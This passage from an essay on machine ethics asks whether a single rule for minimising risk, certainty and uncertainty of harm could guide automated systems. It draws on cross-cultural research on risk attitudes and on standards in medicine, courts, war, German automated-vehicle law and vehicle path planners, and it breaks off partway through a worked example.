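Suppose someone can choose between a 50% chance of winning €20 and a sure payment of €8. The lottery pays €10 on average, so a person who takes the €8 gives up an average of €2 to avoid the gamble. An economist can vary the sure payment to find the person's certainty equivalent, which is the amount they value as much as the lottery. A person is risk averse if their certainty equivalent is below €10, risk neutral if it is €10, and risk seeking if it is above €10.

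The same method works for unknown probabilities. If a person values a bet on Ellsberg's 50–50 urn at €9 and the same bet on the urn with an unknown mix at €7, the €2 difference measures their aversion to not knowing the odds.

Economists use "risk" differently from the low-risk criterion. They hold the average outcome fixed and ask whether people mind the spread around it. The low-risk criterion depends only on the average, so a machine that follows it is risk neutral about harm. Premise 3 could therefore fail either because countries differ in their attitudes to risk or because they all depart from risk neutrality.

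### Eighty thousand people in 76 countries

The largest study is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) present in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In 2012 the polling company Gallup interviewed about 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. Each country's sample was nationally representative and typically included about 1,000 people.

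Each person made five hypothetical choices between a lottery with a 50% chance of a prize and a sure payment. The sure payment rose after they chose the lottery and fell after they chose the payment. The researchers scaled the sums to local household incomes. Each person also rated how willing they were to take risks in general, on an 11-point scale. The researchers then combined the lottery choices and the rating into one score, with roughly equal weights.

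Average risk tolerance varied widely between countries and differed significantly in 78% of the 2,850 possible pairs. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East, while Western Europeans were relatively risk averse.

Differences between countries made up only 9% of the total variation in willingness to take risks, and the rest was between people in the same country. The typical gap between two people from different countries is therefore only about 5% larger than the gap between two people from the same country.

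Some of the variation within countries is probably noise, because people do not always answer such questions the same way twice. Falk and colleagues consider a very pessimistic assumption about this noise, which would triple the share of variation that lies between countries to about 27%. They are confident that the true share is below half.

Even small differences between countries can matter to a designer who sets a machine by majority opinion. Average willingness to take risks was 0.34 standard deviations above the world mean in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.12 below it in Eastern Europe. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from sub-Saharan Africa is more willing to take risks than a random person from Eastern Europe about 63% of the time. That difference could change what the majority wants, but a setting that suited the majority in either region would suit many other people there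 badly.

Attitudes to risk also differ within countries. Women were more risk averse than men in 95% of the countries, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. A car that adjusted its caution only by country, as Pölzler's relativistic car might, would not account for that difference.

### Losses and small probabilities

The lotteries in the Global Preference Survey offered only gains, but a rule for moral dilemmas is about harm, so losses are a closer comparison. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, used hypothetical lotteries over both gains and losses in 53 countries. In every country, people were on average risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses, though the degree of risk aversion varied. A person who is risk seeking about losses would rather take a 50% chance of losing €20 than lose €10 for certain.

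This offers some support for the low-certainty criterion. When two options have the same expected loss, people who are risk seeking about losses pick the one less likely to cause a loss.

However, the pattern doesn't hold at every probability. *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) reports experiments with 2,939 students in 30 countries, who played for real money adjusted to local prices. L'Haridon and Vieider criticise the 53-country survey for asking about gains and losses in different ways, which makes the answers hard to compare. Their own experiment used 28 lotteries with a range of probabilities to see how attitudes change with the odds.

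They found that people everywhere respond too weakly to differences in probability. In their model, a person treats a probability p as if it were

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, then w(p) = p and the person gives each probability its actual weight. For losses, the pooled estimates for all the students were α = 0.641 and β = 0.941. A one-in-eight chance of losing €20 then counts as 0.22 instead of 0.125, so it seems as bad as losing about €4.40 for certain, although the expected loss is €2.50. A seven-in-eight chance counts as 0.77 instead of 0.875, so it seems less bad than losing the expected amount for certain.

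On these estimates, the typical student would rather lose €4 for certain than take a one-in-eight chance of losing €20. Yet the gamble is better under the three criteria, because it has a lower probability of loss and a lower expected loss, and the two options tie on uncertainty since both sets of odds are exact. The student's preference is not unusual, as people who buy insurance usually pay more than their expected loss.

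Premise 3 is about what people prefer, so a defender who calls the preference a mistake is arguing that the rule is correct, not that people accept it. Students with higher grades did come closer to weighting outcomes by their stated probabilities, which fits the view that the preference is a mistake.

Differences between countries could also reverse this choice. Students in Guatemala were mildly risk seeking about losses at every probability, so they would take the gamble. Students in Cambodia and Ethiopia were strongly risk averse about unlikely losses and strongly risk seeking about likely ones.

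#### Rich countries and poor countries

Students in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk, especially for gains. Those in Germany, Australia and the United States were among the most cautious, and those in Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria were among the least cautious. This is surprising because studies within a single country usually find that richer people take more risks.

L'Haridon and Vieider also cite an experiment with a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, whose attitudes were similar to those of the Ethiopian students. This matters because students in poor countries might come from unusually rich families. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of a 2026 review by several of the Global Preference Survey's researchers, describes the same contrast between people and countries. If wealth drives the difference, a country's attitude to risk could change within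 a generation or two of fast growth, and any machine tuned to it would go out of date.

As in the larger survey, most of the variation was between individuals. A student's country explained 13.3% of the variation in overall pessimism about gains and 6.4% of the variation in optimism about losses. It explained more than 30% of the variation in how strongly students responded to changes in probability, so countries seem to differ more in this sensitivity than in their students' overall optimism or pessimism.

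L'Haridon and Vieider found that risk attitudes were strongly linked to national income but had little link to the genetic diversity of a country's population, while an analysis of the Global Preference Survey found roughly the reverse. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that a question about willingness to take risks "in general" measures more than attitudes to known odds. The 2026 review by Becker, Borner and colleagues, *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, concludes that the available data sets show broadly similar patterns, but that some results depend systematically on how researchers measure preferences.

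#### Unknown probabilities

The Global Preference Survey gave people the odds, so it cannot test the low-uncertainty criterion. The 30-country experiment can test it because it also included 16 lotteries without precise probabilities. In a companion paper, l'Haridon, Vieider and others (2018) reported that students in every country disliked unknown odds when they stood to gain, but that the dislike was much weaker when they stood to lose.

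There is good evidence that people in many countries prefer known odds, as Ellsberg's respondents did. But the preference is strongest for winning money and weakest for losses, which gives the proposal less support because losses are more like harm.

### How risky an option seems

People who make different choices may still have the same attitude to risk. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, distinguished how risky an option seems to a person from how much the person dislikes that risk. In their model, the most that someone will pay for a gamble is

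price = V − b × R

where V is the gamble's expected value, R is how risky it seems, and b is how strongly the person dislikes perceived risk. Suppose two people look at a gamble worth $100 on average, and b is 2 for both. If R is 30 for one and 20 for the other, they will offer $40 and $60. An observer might conclude that the second person is bolder, but they only see less risk.

Weber and Hsee asked 86 American, 85 Chinese, 81 Polish and 31 German students how much they would pay for each of 12 hypothetical investments, which had an average expected value of $682. The students also rated each investment's riskiness from 0 to 100.

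| Students | Average price offered | Average perceived risk | Share averse to perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | $320 | 52.2 | 76% |
| German | similar to the American price | 47.4 | 71% |
| Polish | $352 | 46.8 | 70% |
| Chinese | $487 | 41.9 | 67% |

The Chinese students offered the highest prices and saw the least risk. The shares in the last column did not differ significantly, so the researchers attributed the difference in prices almost entirely to how much risk the students perceived.

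They suggested that in more collectivist societies, relatives and friends help people who suffer a large loss. If so, the Chinese students were right to see less risk, because a bad investment would cost them less. The four countries ranked in the same order on perceived risk as on individualism, as this explanation predicts, but four countries are a small sample.

This is probably the most useful finding for defenders of a universal rule. If societies share an aversion to risk and differ only in how much risk they face or think they face, they disagree about facts. A single rule could take those facts as inputs, just as it could allow for the distance to the nearest hospital.

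Using the study this way has several problems. Its samples were small, so it could have missed a real difference. For example, the average value of b was 1.59 for the Americans and 0.66 for the Chinese, a large gap that was only marginally significant. Weber and Hsee also call their study an opening chapter and warn against treating students at big-city universities as typical of their countries.

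"Perceived risk" also depended on what the students took risk to mean. One investment could lose as much as $8,100 and another at most $2,400, but their expected losses were almost equal, at $1,132 and $1,080. Students from all four countries rated the first as riskier, presumably because of its worst outcome. Their shared judgment was apparently closer to maximin than to expected harm. The finding that people dislike whatever they regard as risky does not show that they would accept a machine's definition of risk.

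Better training may not remove national differences in how people perceive risk. For *Cross-cultural differences in risk perception* (1997), Bontempo, Bottom and Weber asked students in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and securities analysts in Taiwan, to rate the riskiness of lotteries. The ratings differed by nationality but not between students and analysts.

Designers can't rely on their intuitions about other countries either. As Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes* reports, Hsee and Weber found that people who tried to allow for culture when predicting foreigners' attitudes to risk got them wrong. For example, a common stereotype was that the Chinese were more cautious.

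### Which dangers a society fears

Everyone in these studies agreed that losing money was bad, but societies may disagree about which dangers deserve attention at all. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no society can worry about every danger it faces, so each selects some to fear. They argued that this selection supports the society's institutions and helps its members decide whom to blame when things go wrong.

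One of Douglas and Wildavsky's examples was the Lele people of central Africa, who suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They similarly attributed Americans' fear of pollution to the growth of groups that distrusted big business and government.

If this is right, societies will disagree about how severe different harms are before anyone estimates their probability. A machine could have perfect information about the odds of injury and still leave out a harm that local people fear more.

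Critics reply that asbestos and radiation are dangerous whatever social purpose the fear of them serves. The theory is also hard to test, because people can usually find some social purpose for a fear after the fact. When researchers such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg surveyed people in the 1990s, the theory's cultural types explained only a small part of the differences in what individuals feared.

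A weaker claim, that societies perceive the same dangers differently, has better support. In *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, Weber and Ancker review the research and conclude that perceptions of risk differ between cultures. They also note that American and European health and safety policies show different patterns of precaution, which are too complex for any simple explanation. Such patterns would be hard to capture with one setting for caution in each country.

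#### Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index

The psychologist Geert Hofstede gave each country a single score on his uncertainty avoidance index, which he based mainly on surveys of IBM employees. The index is meant to measure how threatened a society feels by uncertain or unfamiliar situations. It sounds like a measure of how much each country would care about the low-uncertainty criterion.

The survey questions behind Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index suggest that it does not measure attitudes to risk. According to Falk and colleagues, the questions cover how often people feel nervous or tense, how good their health is, whether a manager needs precise answers to subordinates' questions, and whether employees should ever break a company's rules. None of the questions is about odds, and Hofstede warned against confusing uncertainty avoidance with risk avoidance. The respondents were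 IBM employees, who are not representative of their countries. The published data contain only national scores, so nobody can use them to compare people within a country.

Researchers disagree about how well the index predicts choices. Rieger and colleagues found that it helped to explain attitudes to risk in their 53 countries. Falk and colleagues found a moderate correlation of −0.38 between the index and willingness to take risks, though the two measures often gave different results for particular regions. L'Haridon and Vieider found that Hofstede's scales explained almost nothing about their students' choices, even though they had used the scales to choose some of their countries, which should have made an effect easier to find. The index is therefore a poor basis for deciding how cautious a machine should be, and the differences it records are weak evidence against a universal rule.

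### From one's own money to other people's injuries

In all these lottery studies, people chose for themselves, could keep what they won, and hurt nobody else if they lost. The three-criteria rule, by contrast, would distribute harm among people who had not agreed to the gamble and might gain nothing from it.

People's attitudes to risks they choose may not carry over to risks that others impose on them. A motorcyclist who enjoys taking risks may still want bus drivers to be careful. Weber and Hsee's explanation, which relies on families helping with financial losses, is also less convincing for physical harm because a family can't reverse a death.

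A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people take slightly more risk on average when choosing for someone else than for themselves. But a person who picks an investment or a treatment for a friend is trying to benefit that friend, whereas a vehicle in an emergency may have to endanger one stranger to protect another.

The Global Preference Survey measured both altruism and willingness to take risks, and the correlation between the two national averages was almost exactly zero (−0.015). The willingness of people in a country to take risks with their own money is therefore a very poor guide to how generous they are to others, and it may be an equally poor guide to how they want machines to treat strangers.

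The Moral Machine has the opposite limitation, because its questions involved harm to other people but never varied the odds. Researchers could combine the two methods by asking people in many countries to choose between, for example, injuring one stranger for certain and taking a one-in-eight chance of injuring eight. Both options have the same expected harm, so a preference for low risk would not decide between them, but a preference for low certainty would favour the gamble. If attitudes to money carried over, most of the students in l'Haridon and Vieider's study would choose the certain injury, and those in Guatemala would take the gamble.

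## Whether one rule fits medicine, traffic, courts and war

Surgeons, judges, soldiers and carmakers already work under written standards, which are a good test of premise 4, the claim that what settles a dilemma in one sector settles it in the others. If the premise is true, each standard should roughly match the rule of choosing the option that is lowest on the three criteria, or look like a mistake where it doesn't.

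### Medicine and consent

In most legal systems, a doctor may not treat a competent adult without that person's consent. Suppose a patient needs an operation, but her religion forbids blood transfusions. Her chance of dying is 2% if the surgeons can give her blood and 20% if they can't. Operating with blood has the lower certainty of harm and the lower risk, and uncertainty is equal because the surgeons know both figures equally well. The three-criteria rule looked strongest in cases like this, where the criteria don't conflict. Yet the patient may choose the riskier operation, and a surgeon who gives her blood anyway wrongs her even if she survives.

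In English law, a competent adult may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for no reason at all, so this patient's right to refuse a transfusion doesn't depend on her own harm weights. A defender of the rule could say that those weights favour refusal because a forced transfusion is itself a grave harm to her, and that may be true. But a doctor who could prove that blood was the better option by her weights would still have to accept her refusal.

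Low risk matters in medicine, but mostly because it determines which options a patient can choose from. Regulators compare risks and benefits when they decide which drugs to approve, and a patient can't usually insist on a treatment that her doctors think would do her more harm than good.

### Courts and the threshold of proof

A criminal court has to convict or acquit without being sure that the defendant is guilty. Let p be the probability of guilt on the evidence, and suppose that a false conviction is k times as bad as a false acquittal. If a false acquittal counts as a harm of 1 and a correct verdict as 0, convicting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × k and acquitting has an expected harm of p. Convicting does less expected harm when

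(1 − p) × k < p, which is the same as p > k/(k + 1)

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.5. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The ten-to-one ratio comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

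The defender can point out that this is one rule with different inputs. In common-law countries, most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not, which fits a dispute over money where a mistake is about as bad for either side. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which fits a higher k, although judges rarely put a number on it. The same formula works for a vehicle that has detected a shape in the road. If hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/101, or about 1%. These examples are probably the best evidence for premise 4.

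The critic replies that the moral content is in the inputs. Suppose two judges agree that the probability of guilt is 0.95. One thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal (k = 10), so she convicts. The other thinks it is 100 times as bad (k = 100), which raises the threshold for conviction to 0.99, so he acquits. No one can determine from the evidence which value of k is right.

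The formula also assumes that punishing a guilty person does no harm. If punishment does a harm of s, the threshold becomes k/(k + 1 − s). With k at 10 and s at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.95. Societies could easily differ on the moral question of whether a guilty person's suffering in prison should count.

Of the three criteria, only low risk produces these thresholds. If p is 0.8 and k is 10, the risk is 2 for convicting and 0.8 for acquitting, so low risk favors acquittal. But the probability of a wrong verdict is 0.2 for convicting and 0.8 for acquitting, so low certainty favors conviction. On its own, low certainty would set the threshold at 0.5 in every trial, however severe the punishment. Low uncertainty can't resolve this conflict, because any vagueness about the probability of guilt affects both verdicts equally.

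A well-known hypothetical case suggests that even the right threshold would not be enough. In a yard of 25 prisoners, 24 attack a guard and one takes no part, but nobody can tell which one. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.96, which is above the 0.91 threshold. Convicting all 25 does a harm of 10 and acquitting them all does a harm of 24, so the low-risk criterion requires convicting everyone, including a man who is certainly innocent. Most people who discuss the case think that a court should convict nobody on this evidence alone, perhaps because none of it is about any particular prisoner. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their consequences, can try to explain this by arguing that if courts convicted on such evidence, a prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of the attack. But that explanation adds a harm that the simple formula left out.

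Lawyers' duties are even further from the formula. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a defence lawyer whose client has lied under oath must, as a last resort, tell the court. In England, a barrister in the same position must ask the client for permission to correct the lie. If the client refuses, the barrister must withdraw from the case but may not reveal the lie. Neither lawyer estimates how much harm the lie will do in that case.

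### War

In the law of war, the principle of distinction forbids an attacker to target civilians, even if doing so would reduce total expected harm. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains both principles, and countries that never ratified it, such as the United States, accept both as customary law.

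Suppose a commander has good reason to believe that bombing a town and killing 100 civilians would frighten the enemy into surrendering, preventing a battle in which 1,000 soldiers would die. If every death counts the same, the low-risk criterion favours the bombing, even though it is a war crime. A defender of the criterion could count each civilian death as 20 soldiers' deaths, so that the bombing scores 2,000 against the battle's 1,000 and is rejected. But if the battle would kill 3,000 soldiers, the criterion would favour the bombing again, and the bombing would still be a war crime.

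Proportionality is closer to a calculation, but it weighs a military gain, such as destroying a bridge, against harm to civilians, and the law gives no rate for converting one into the other. Enemy soldiers' deaths do not count against the attack, whereas the table for the cyclist's case counted injury to anyone.

Some of the protocol's other rules resemble the three criteria. When several military targets would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. This is the low-risk criterion, applied only to civilians and only after other rules have removed the forbidden options. If the attacker is unsure whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The low-uncertainty criterion would count the doubt against an option but would not determine whether to treat the person as a civilian.

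### Traffic: the German rules and the law that followed

Germany was among the first countries to write rules for automated vehicles in unavoidable accidents. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, drew up 20 rules, and several of them favour low risk. The authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to do less harm than human drivers. Manufacturers should design them so that dilemmas don't arise. When harm is unavoidable, a vehicle should damage property or injure animals if this prevents injury to people.

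The ninth rule restricts how a vehicle may reduce harm to people. The vehicle may not distinguish between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. People who help create traffic risks may not sacrifice those who don't. So if a vehicle could save its two passengers only by swerving into a pedestrian on the pavement, the low-risk criterion would favour swerving, but the ninth rule would presumably forbid it.

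The same rule adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Schuster (2023), in *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, observes that the commission deliberately left unclear which situations this covers. The eighth rule is more of a problem for the proposal because it states that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

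The commission's rules were not binding, but parliament turned some of them into law in July 2021. The act allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. When a vehicle cannot avoid all harm, its system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weight them by personal characteristics. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service, describes both requirements as current law.

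Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the act does not define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a vehicle may hit a jaywalker instead of someone who is obeying the law. The act also does not clearly state whether a vehicle may take account of how many people it would hit. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge find it plausible that the act forbids offsetting lives, as the commission did, but they want the public sector, not companies, to settle the question.

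The three-criteria rule seems to comply with the ban on using personal characteristics, but they could still affect its decisions through the severity score. An elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a vehicle that estimated severity accurately would tend to hit the young one. A 2022 German law on scarce intensive care had a similar problem. It required doctors to go by patients' short-term chances of survival and not by age, but as Schuster notes, age is widely considered a risk factor for poor short-term survival. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law in 2025, ruling that the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

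Other authorities have adopted common standards for many countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets requirements for fully automated vehicles across the EU. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, these include a ban on discriminating by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for driverless systems. According to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and countries such as Canada must still write the framework into their own law.

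These agreements show that countries can share a standard within one sector. But a minimum safety level doesn't determine whom a vehicle should endanger when every option endangers somebody. Two vehicles could be equally safe overall and still respond in opposite ways to the same emergency.

#### Risk in ordinary driving

Vehicles also distribute risk during normal driving. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), people in Germany chose where an automated car should drive between two other road users. The closer it drove to one of them, the more likely it was to hit that one, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall probability of a collision.

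A collision is therefore least likely if the automated car stays in the middle, but the risk is not always lowest there. Suppose the automated car is empty, the car on the left carries five people, and the car on the right carries one. In the middle, the automated car has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car, so the expected number of deaths is six in a million. If it moves right, the chances might become 0.6 in a million for the left car and 1.6 in a million for the right. The total chance of a collision rises from 2 to 2.2 in a million, but the expected number of deaths falls to 0.6 × 5 + 1.6 × 1 = 4.6 in a million.

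On average, participants moved the vehicle towards the car with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as its passenger. They apparently cared more about low risk than about low certainty. But when the car on the left held four or five people, they kept further from a lone cyclist on the right than from a car with one person in it, although a crash would have killed either. Krügel and Uhl suggest that one could justify this because cyclists impose less risk on others, which is not one of the three criteria.

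How much participants would pay for a hypothetical coin-toss gamble had no detectable link to where they put the car. This is another reason to doubt that people's attitudes to risking money carry over to risking injury to others. The results cover one country and include only the 1,807 of 4,104 people who correctly answered two questions about how the task worked.

### Whether trolley cases can inform vehicle ethics

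Goodall wanted to replace trolley problems with risk management. Several philosophers go further, arguing that trolley cases have little or no relevance to vehicles. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice will rarely face such a dilemma, and that a car too fast to avoid one will rarely have enough control to choose. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about outcomes known in advance.

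Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts for the sake of argument that vehicles will never meet a trolley case. An idealised case can still isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally, just as the ideal gas law helps to predict how real gases behave even though it describes gases that don't exist.

The most important case for the low-risk criterion is that of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If harm is all that counts, the surgeon ought to do it, but most people think it would be seriously wrong. In Keeling's traffic version, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let him hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake. If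 that is right, it matters whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

Keeling answers Nyholm and Smids by separating two things a car needs to make a decision, a utility function and probabilities for the outcomes. Trolley cases help with the utility function, which designers have to specify whether or not the outcomes are certain.

This reply seems right, and it applies to the three criteria too, because low risk depends on a severity score. But the argument about the motorcyclist depends on trusting an intuition, and a critic who thinks only harm matters will reject it. The difference between doing and allowing harm is also harder to apply to software than to a driver. Schuster argues that a programmer is always acting, whether the command is to brake, steer or carry on, and that on a bend it isn't clear what carrying straight on means.

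### Who bears a risk, who benefits and who agreed to it

Hansson objects to judging a risk only by its size. Suppose two people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. One is a climber who knows the danger and enjoys the sport. The other lives beside a chemical plant, gets no benefit from it, and has never been told about the danger. If death is scored at 100, both have the same risk, 0.01.

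The size of a risk leaves out at least three things:

- **Who bears it.** The same number of expected deaths can be spread over thousands of people or fall on one, like the repairman sent to fix the gas leak.
- **Who benefits.** The plant's owner profits from the danger to the neighbour, while the climber takes a risk for her own enjoyment.
- **Whether those exposed agreed.** The climber chose her risk with good information, and the neighbour had neither a choice nor the information.

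Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Two drivers endanger each other, for example, but both gain from being able to drive. The system may be less fair to a child who lives beside a busy road.

The proposal fits the German rule against sacrificing people who are not involved. Schuster similarly argues that because a car's passengers benefit most from automated driving, it would seem unfair for them to pass its remaining dangers on to outsiders. A manufacturer might answer that human drivers also instinctively protect themselves, and that few people would buy a car that didn't put its passengers first.

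Agreement is the hardest condition to meet in public. Macpherson, Guardia and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk management during times of health uncertainty in Spain* that informed consent seems to deal adequately with risks to individuals, but that environmental and industrial risks to a whole society are harder to understand and accept. Nobody can ask every pedestrian to consent to a vehicle's software. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample to build an overall consensus, but a majority in a survey can't consent for the person who ends up closer to the car.

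#### Counting unfairness as a harm

Consequentialists can reply that these facts belong in the calculation. If it is worse to endanger people without their agreement, the designer can add a penalty for it. With a penalty of 0.02, the neighbour's risk counts as 0.03 and the climber's still counts as 0.01. Keeling's model allows for this, because it defines outcomes broadly enough for the utility function to value killing someone differently from letting someone die. The same method could cover consent in medicine and civilian status in war.

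This is a serious reply, and almost any moral view can perhaps be described this way. But the size of the penalty is a harm weight, and somebody has to justify it. The rule also now needs inputs beyond physics and injury statistics, because the vehicle's sensors can't detect who agreed to what.

Some duties are also hard to capture by adding up harms. If every operation without consent counts as a harm in the total, a surgeon ought to perform one to stop other surgeons from performing five. Most people would say she should not. A consequentialist can answer that people should give extra weight to the wrongs they would commit themselves. Then two machines could rank the same outcomes differently, depending on which of them would do the harm.

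Giving death infinite severity doesn't help either. According to Schuster, German law treats each life as having an absolute maximum value. If that means infinite severity, two deaths are no worse than one, and a one-in-a-billion chance of death has the same infinite expected harm as a certain death. Every car journey carries some chance of death, so the low-risk criterion could no longer rank one journey above another.

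So a defender can keep one formula for all four sectors, but the formula needs a different moral input in each. Premise 4 requires more than shared arithmetic, because the numbers that make a vehicle brake don't help a court set k and don't entitle a surgeon to operate.

### Sacrificing one life under different legal systems

Even within one sector, countries disagree about the trolley problem. In the German version, which the legal scholar Hans Welzel published in 1951, a switchman diverts a runaway freight train away from a full passenger train and into a few track workers. The table gives Schuster's account of how legal systems approach such cases.

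| Legal system | Killing a few people to save more |
|---|---|
| Germany | Unlawful, but the law may excuse someone who kills to save themselves or a person close to them. Most scholars would also excuse the switchman, though the courts have not settled this. |
| English common-law tradition | Rejects weighing lives against each other |
| US Model Penal Code | Does not appear to rule out weighing lives |
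| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Might allow it. The statutes don't settle the question, and scholars disagree about whether necessity makes an act lawful or only excuses it. |

Whether an act is lawful or merely excused affects what the people it endangers may do. If diverting the train were lawful, the track workers would have to accept it, but if it is unlawful and excused, they keep the right to defend themselves, even though the switchman may go unpunished. A decision rule that only returns one option cannot classify an act as wrong but excused.

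The Federal Constitutional Court applied the German view in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane before it hit its target. The passengers would probably have died anyway, so shooting would often have lowered the expected number of deaths. The court held that the law violated the innocent passengers' human dignity and right to life. It left open how criminal law should treat a pilot who fired regardless.

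German law also conflicts with German opinion. Most German volunteers in the 42-country study would have diverted the railway car. A machine built to follow either the law or the majority would conflict with the other, whichever is right.

Suppose all of a hospital's ventilators are in use, one of them by an 83-year-old man, when a 35-year-old father arrives who also needs one. The older man has a 30% chance of surviving on the ventilator, the younger man would have an 80% chance, and either will die without it. The expected number of deaths is 1.7 if the doctor leaves the ventilator where it is and 1.2 if she moves it, so the low-risk criterion favours moving it.

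British recommendations from the pandemic said doctors may be obliged to withdraw treatment from one patient to give it to another with a better chance. The German Ethics Council warned that doing so could be illegal even if the doctor followed clear ethical criteria. Schuster thinks the doctor should leave the older man on the ventilator because he has a secure place, like a passenger who has found a seat in a lifeboat.

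Schuster thinks that when five patients arrive at once and only two ventilators are free, criminal law should leave the choice to the doctor, who could even draw lots. The low-risk criterion would instead require the doctor to choose the two with the best chances.

Automated vehicles make the legal disagreement more pressing, because a programmer decides months or years before the accident. Many German legal scholars think it would be unlawful to program a car to save several people by swerving into an uninvolved pedestrian. They think the programmer might be prosecuted for manslaughter and probably couldn't rely on an excuse, since excuses are for people under acute pressure.

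Schuster disagrees. When the programmer writes the software, nobody knows who will be the lone pedestrian and who will be in the group, so nobody yet has a secure position to lose. Everyone has a better chance of surviving if the car spares as many people as possible. But Schuster would also count it against people if they had caused the danger, unless they were children. Even this defence of saving the greater number therefore needs more than the three criteria.

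## What happened when general ethical rules were built into machines

Doctors, judges and commanders can apply a vague standard by using judgement in each case, but software needs a number or a rule before it runs. Working systems therefore show which moral inputs their designers had to supply.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, covered 49 papers describing 48 machines. It found that most designers assumed one universal moral agent and left little room for culture. It also showed that it can be hard to tell which moral theory a machine follows. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each paper, and after several rounds they still disagreed about four.

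Some researchers think a machine should not act alone when people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that not acting is also a moral choice, and that keeping automated cars off the road would mean accepting accidents the cars could have prevented.

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) note that the survey also found that the machines rarely took uncertainty about outcomes into account. Few of them could have applied the three criteria, which all depend on probabilities. The handling of uncertainty has probably changed most since 2020. Several newer systems work with probabilities and combine more than one moral principle, and a few researchers have begun to adapt their methods to different languages.

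### A vehicle planner that spreads risk

The built system closest to a low-risk rule is a path planner for automated vehicles from the Technical University of Munich. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) believe it is the first ethical planner that both follows the 20 recommendations of a European Commission expert group and applies to a wide variety of traffic situations.

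According to a 2023 article in Tech Briefs, the planner compares thousands of possible manoeuvres in a fraction of a second and estimates the risk each one poses to everyone nearby. It takes into account that a truck can do serious damage to others while suffering little itself, and that the opposite is true of a bicycle. It also factors in responsibility, such as whether people are obeying traffic rules. No manoeuvre may exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and in unclear cases the vehicle waits until the risk to everyone is acceptable.

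The journal version of the paper lists five principles:

- minimise the overall risk
- give priority to the worst-off
- treat people equally
- take responsibility into account
- stay below a maximum acceptable risk

Only the first of these principles is the low-risk criterion, and none corresponds to low certainty or low uncertainty. The designers of the system most like the proposal therefore thought that four other principles were needed besides low risk.

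The principles can conflict. In this invented example, which is much simpler than the real planner, a vehicle plans to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the oncoming lane. The figures are expected harm to each person, in severity points per 100 manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Truck driver | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
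| Pass wide, in the oncoming lane | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Passing close has the lower total, but passing wide is better for whoever is worst off. Suppose the designer gives a weight of w to the total and 1 − w to the worst-off person's risk. Passing close then scores

10w + 9(1 − w) = 9 + w

and passing wide scores

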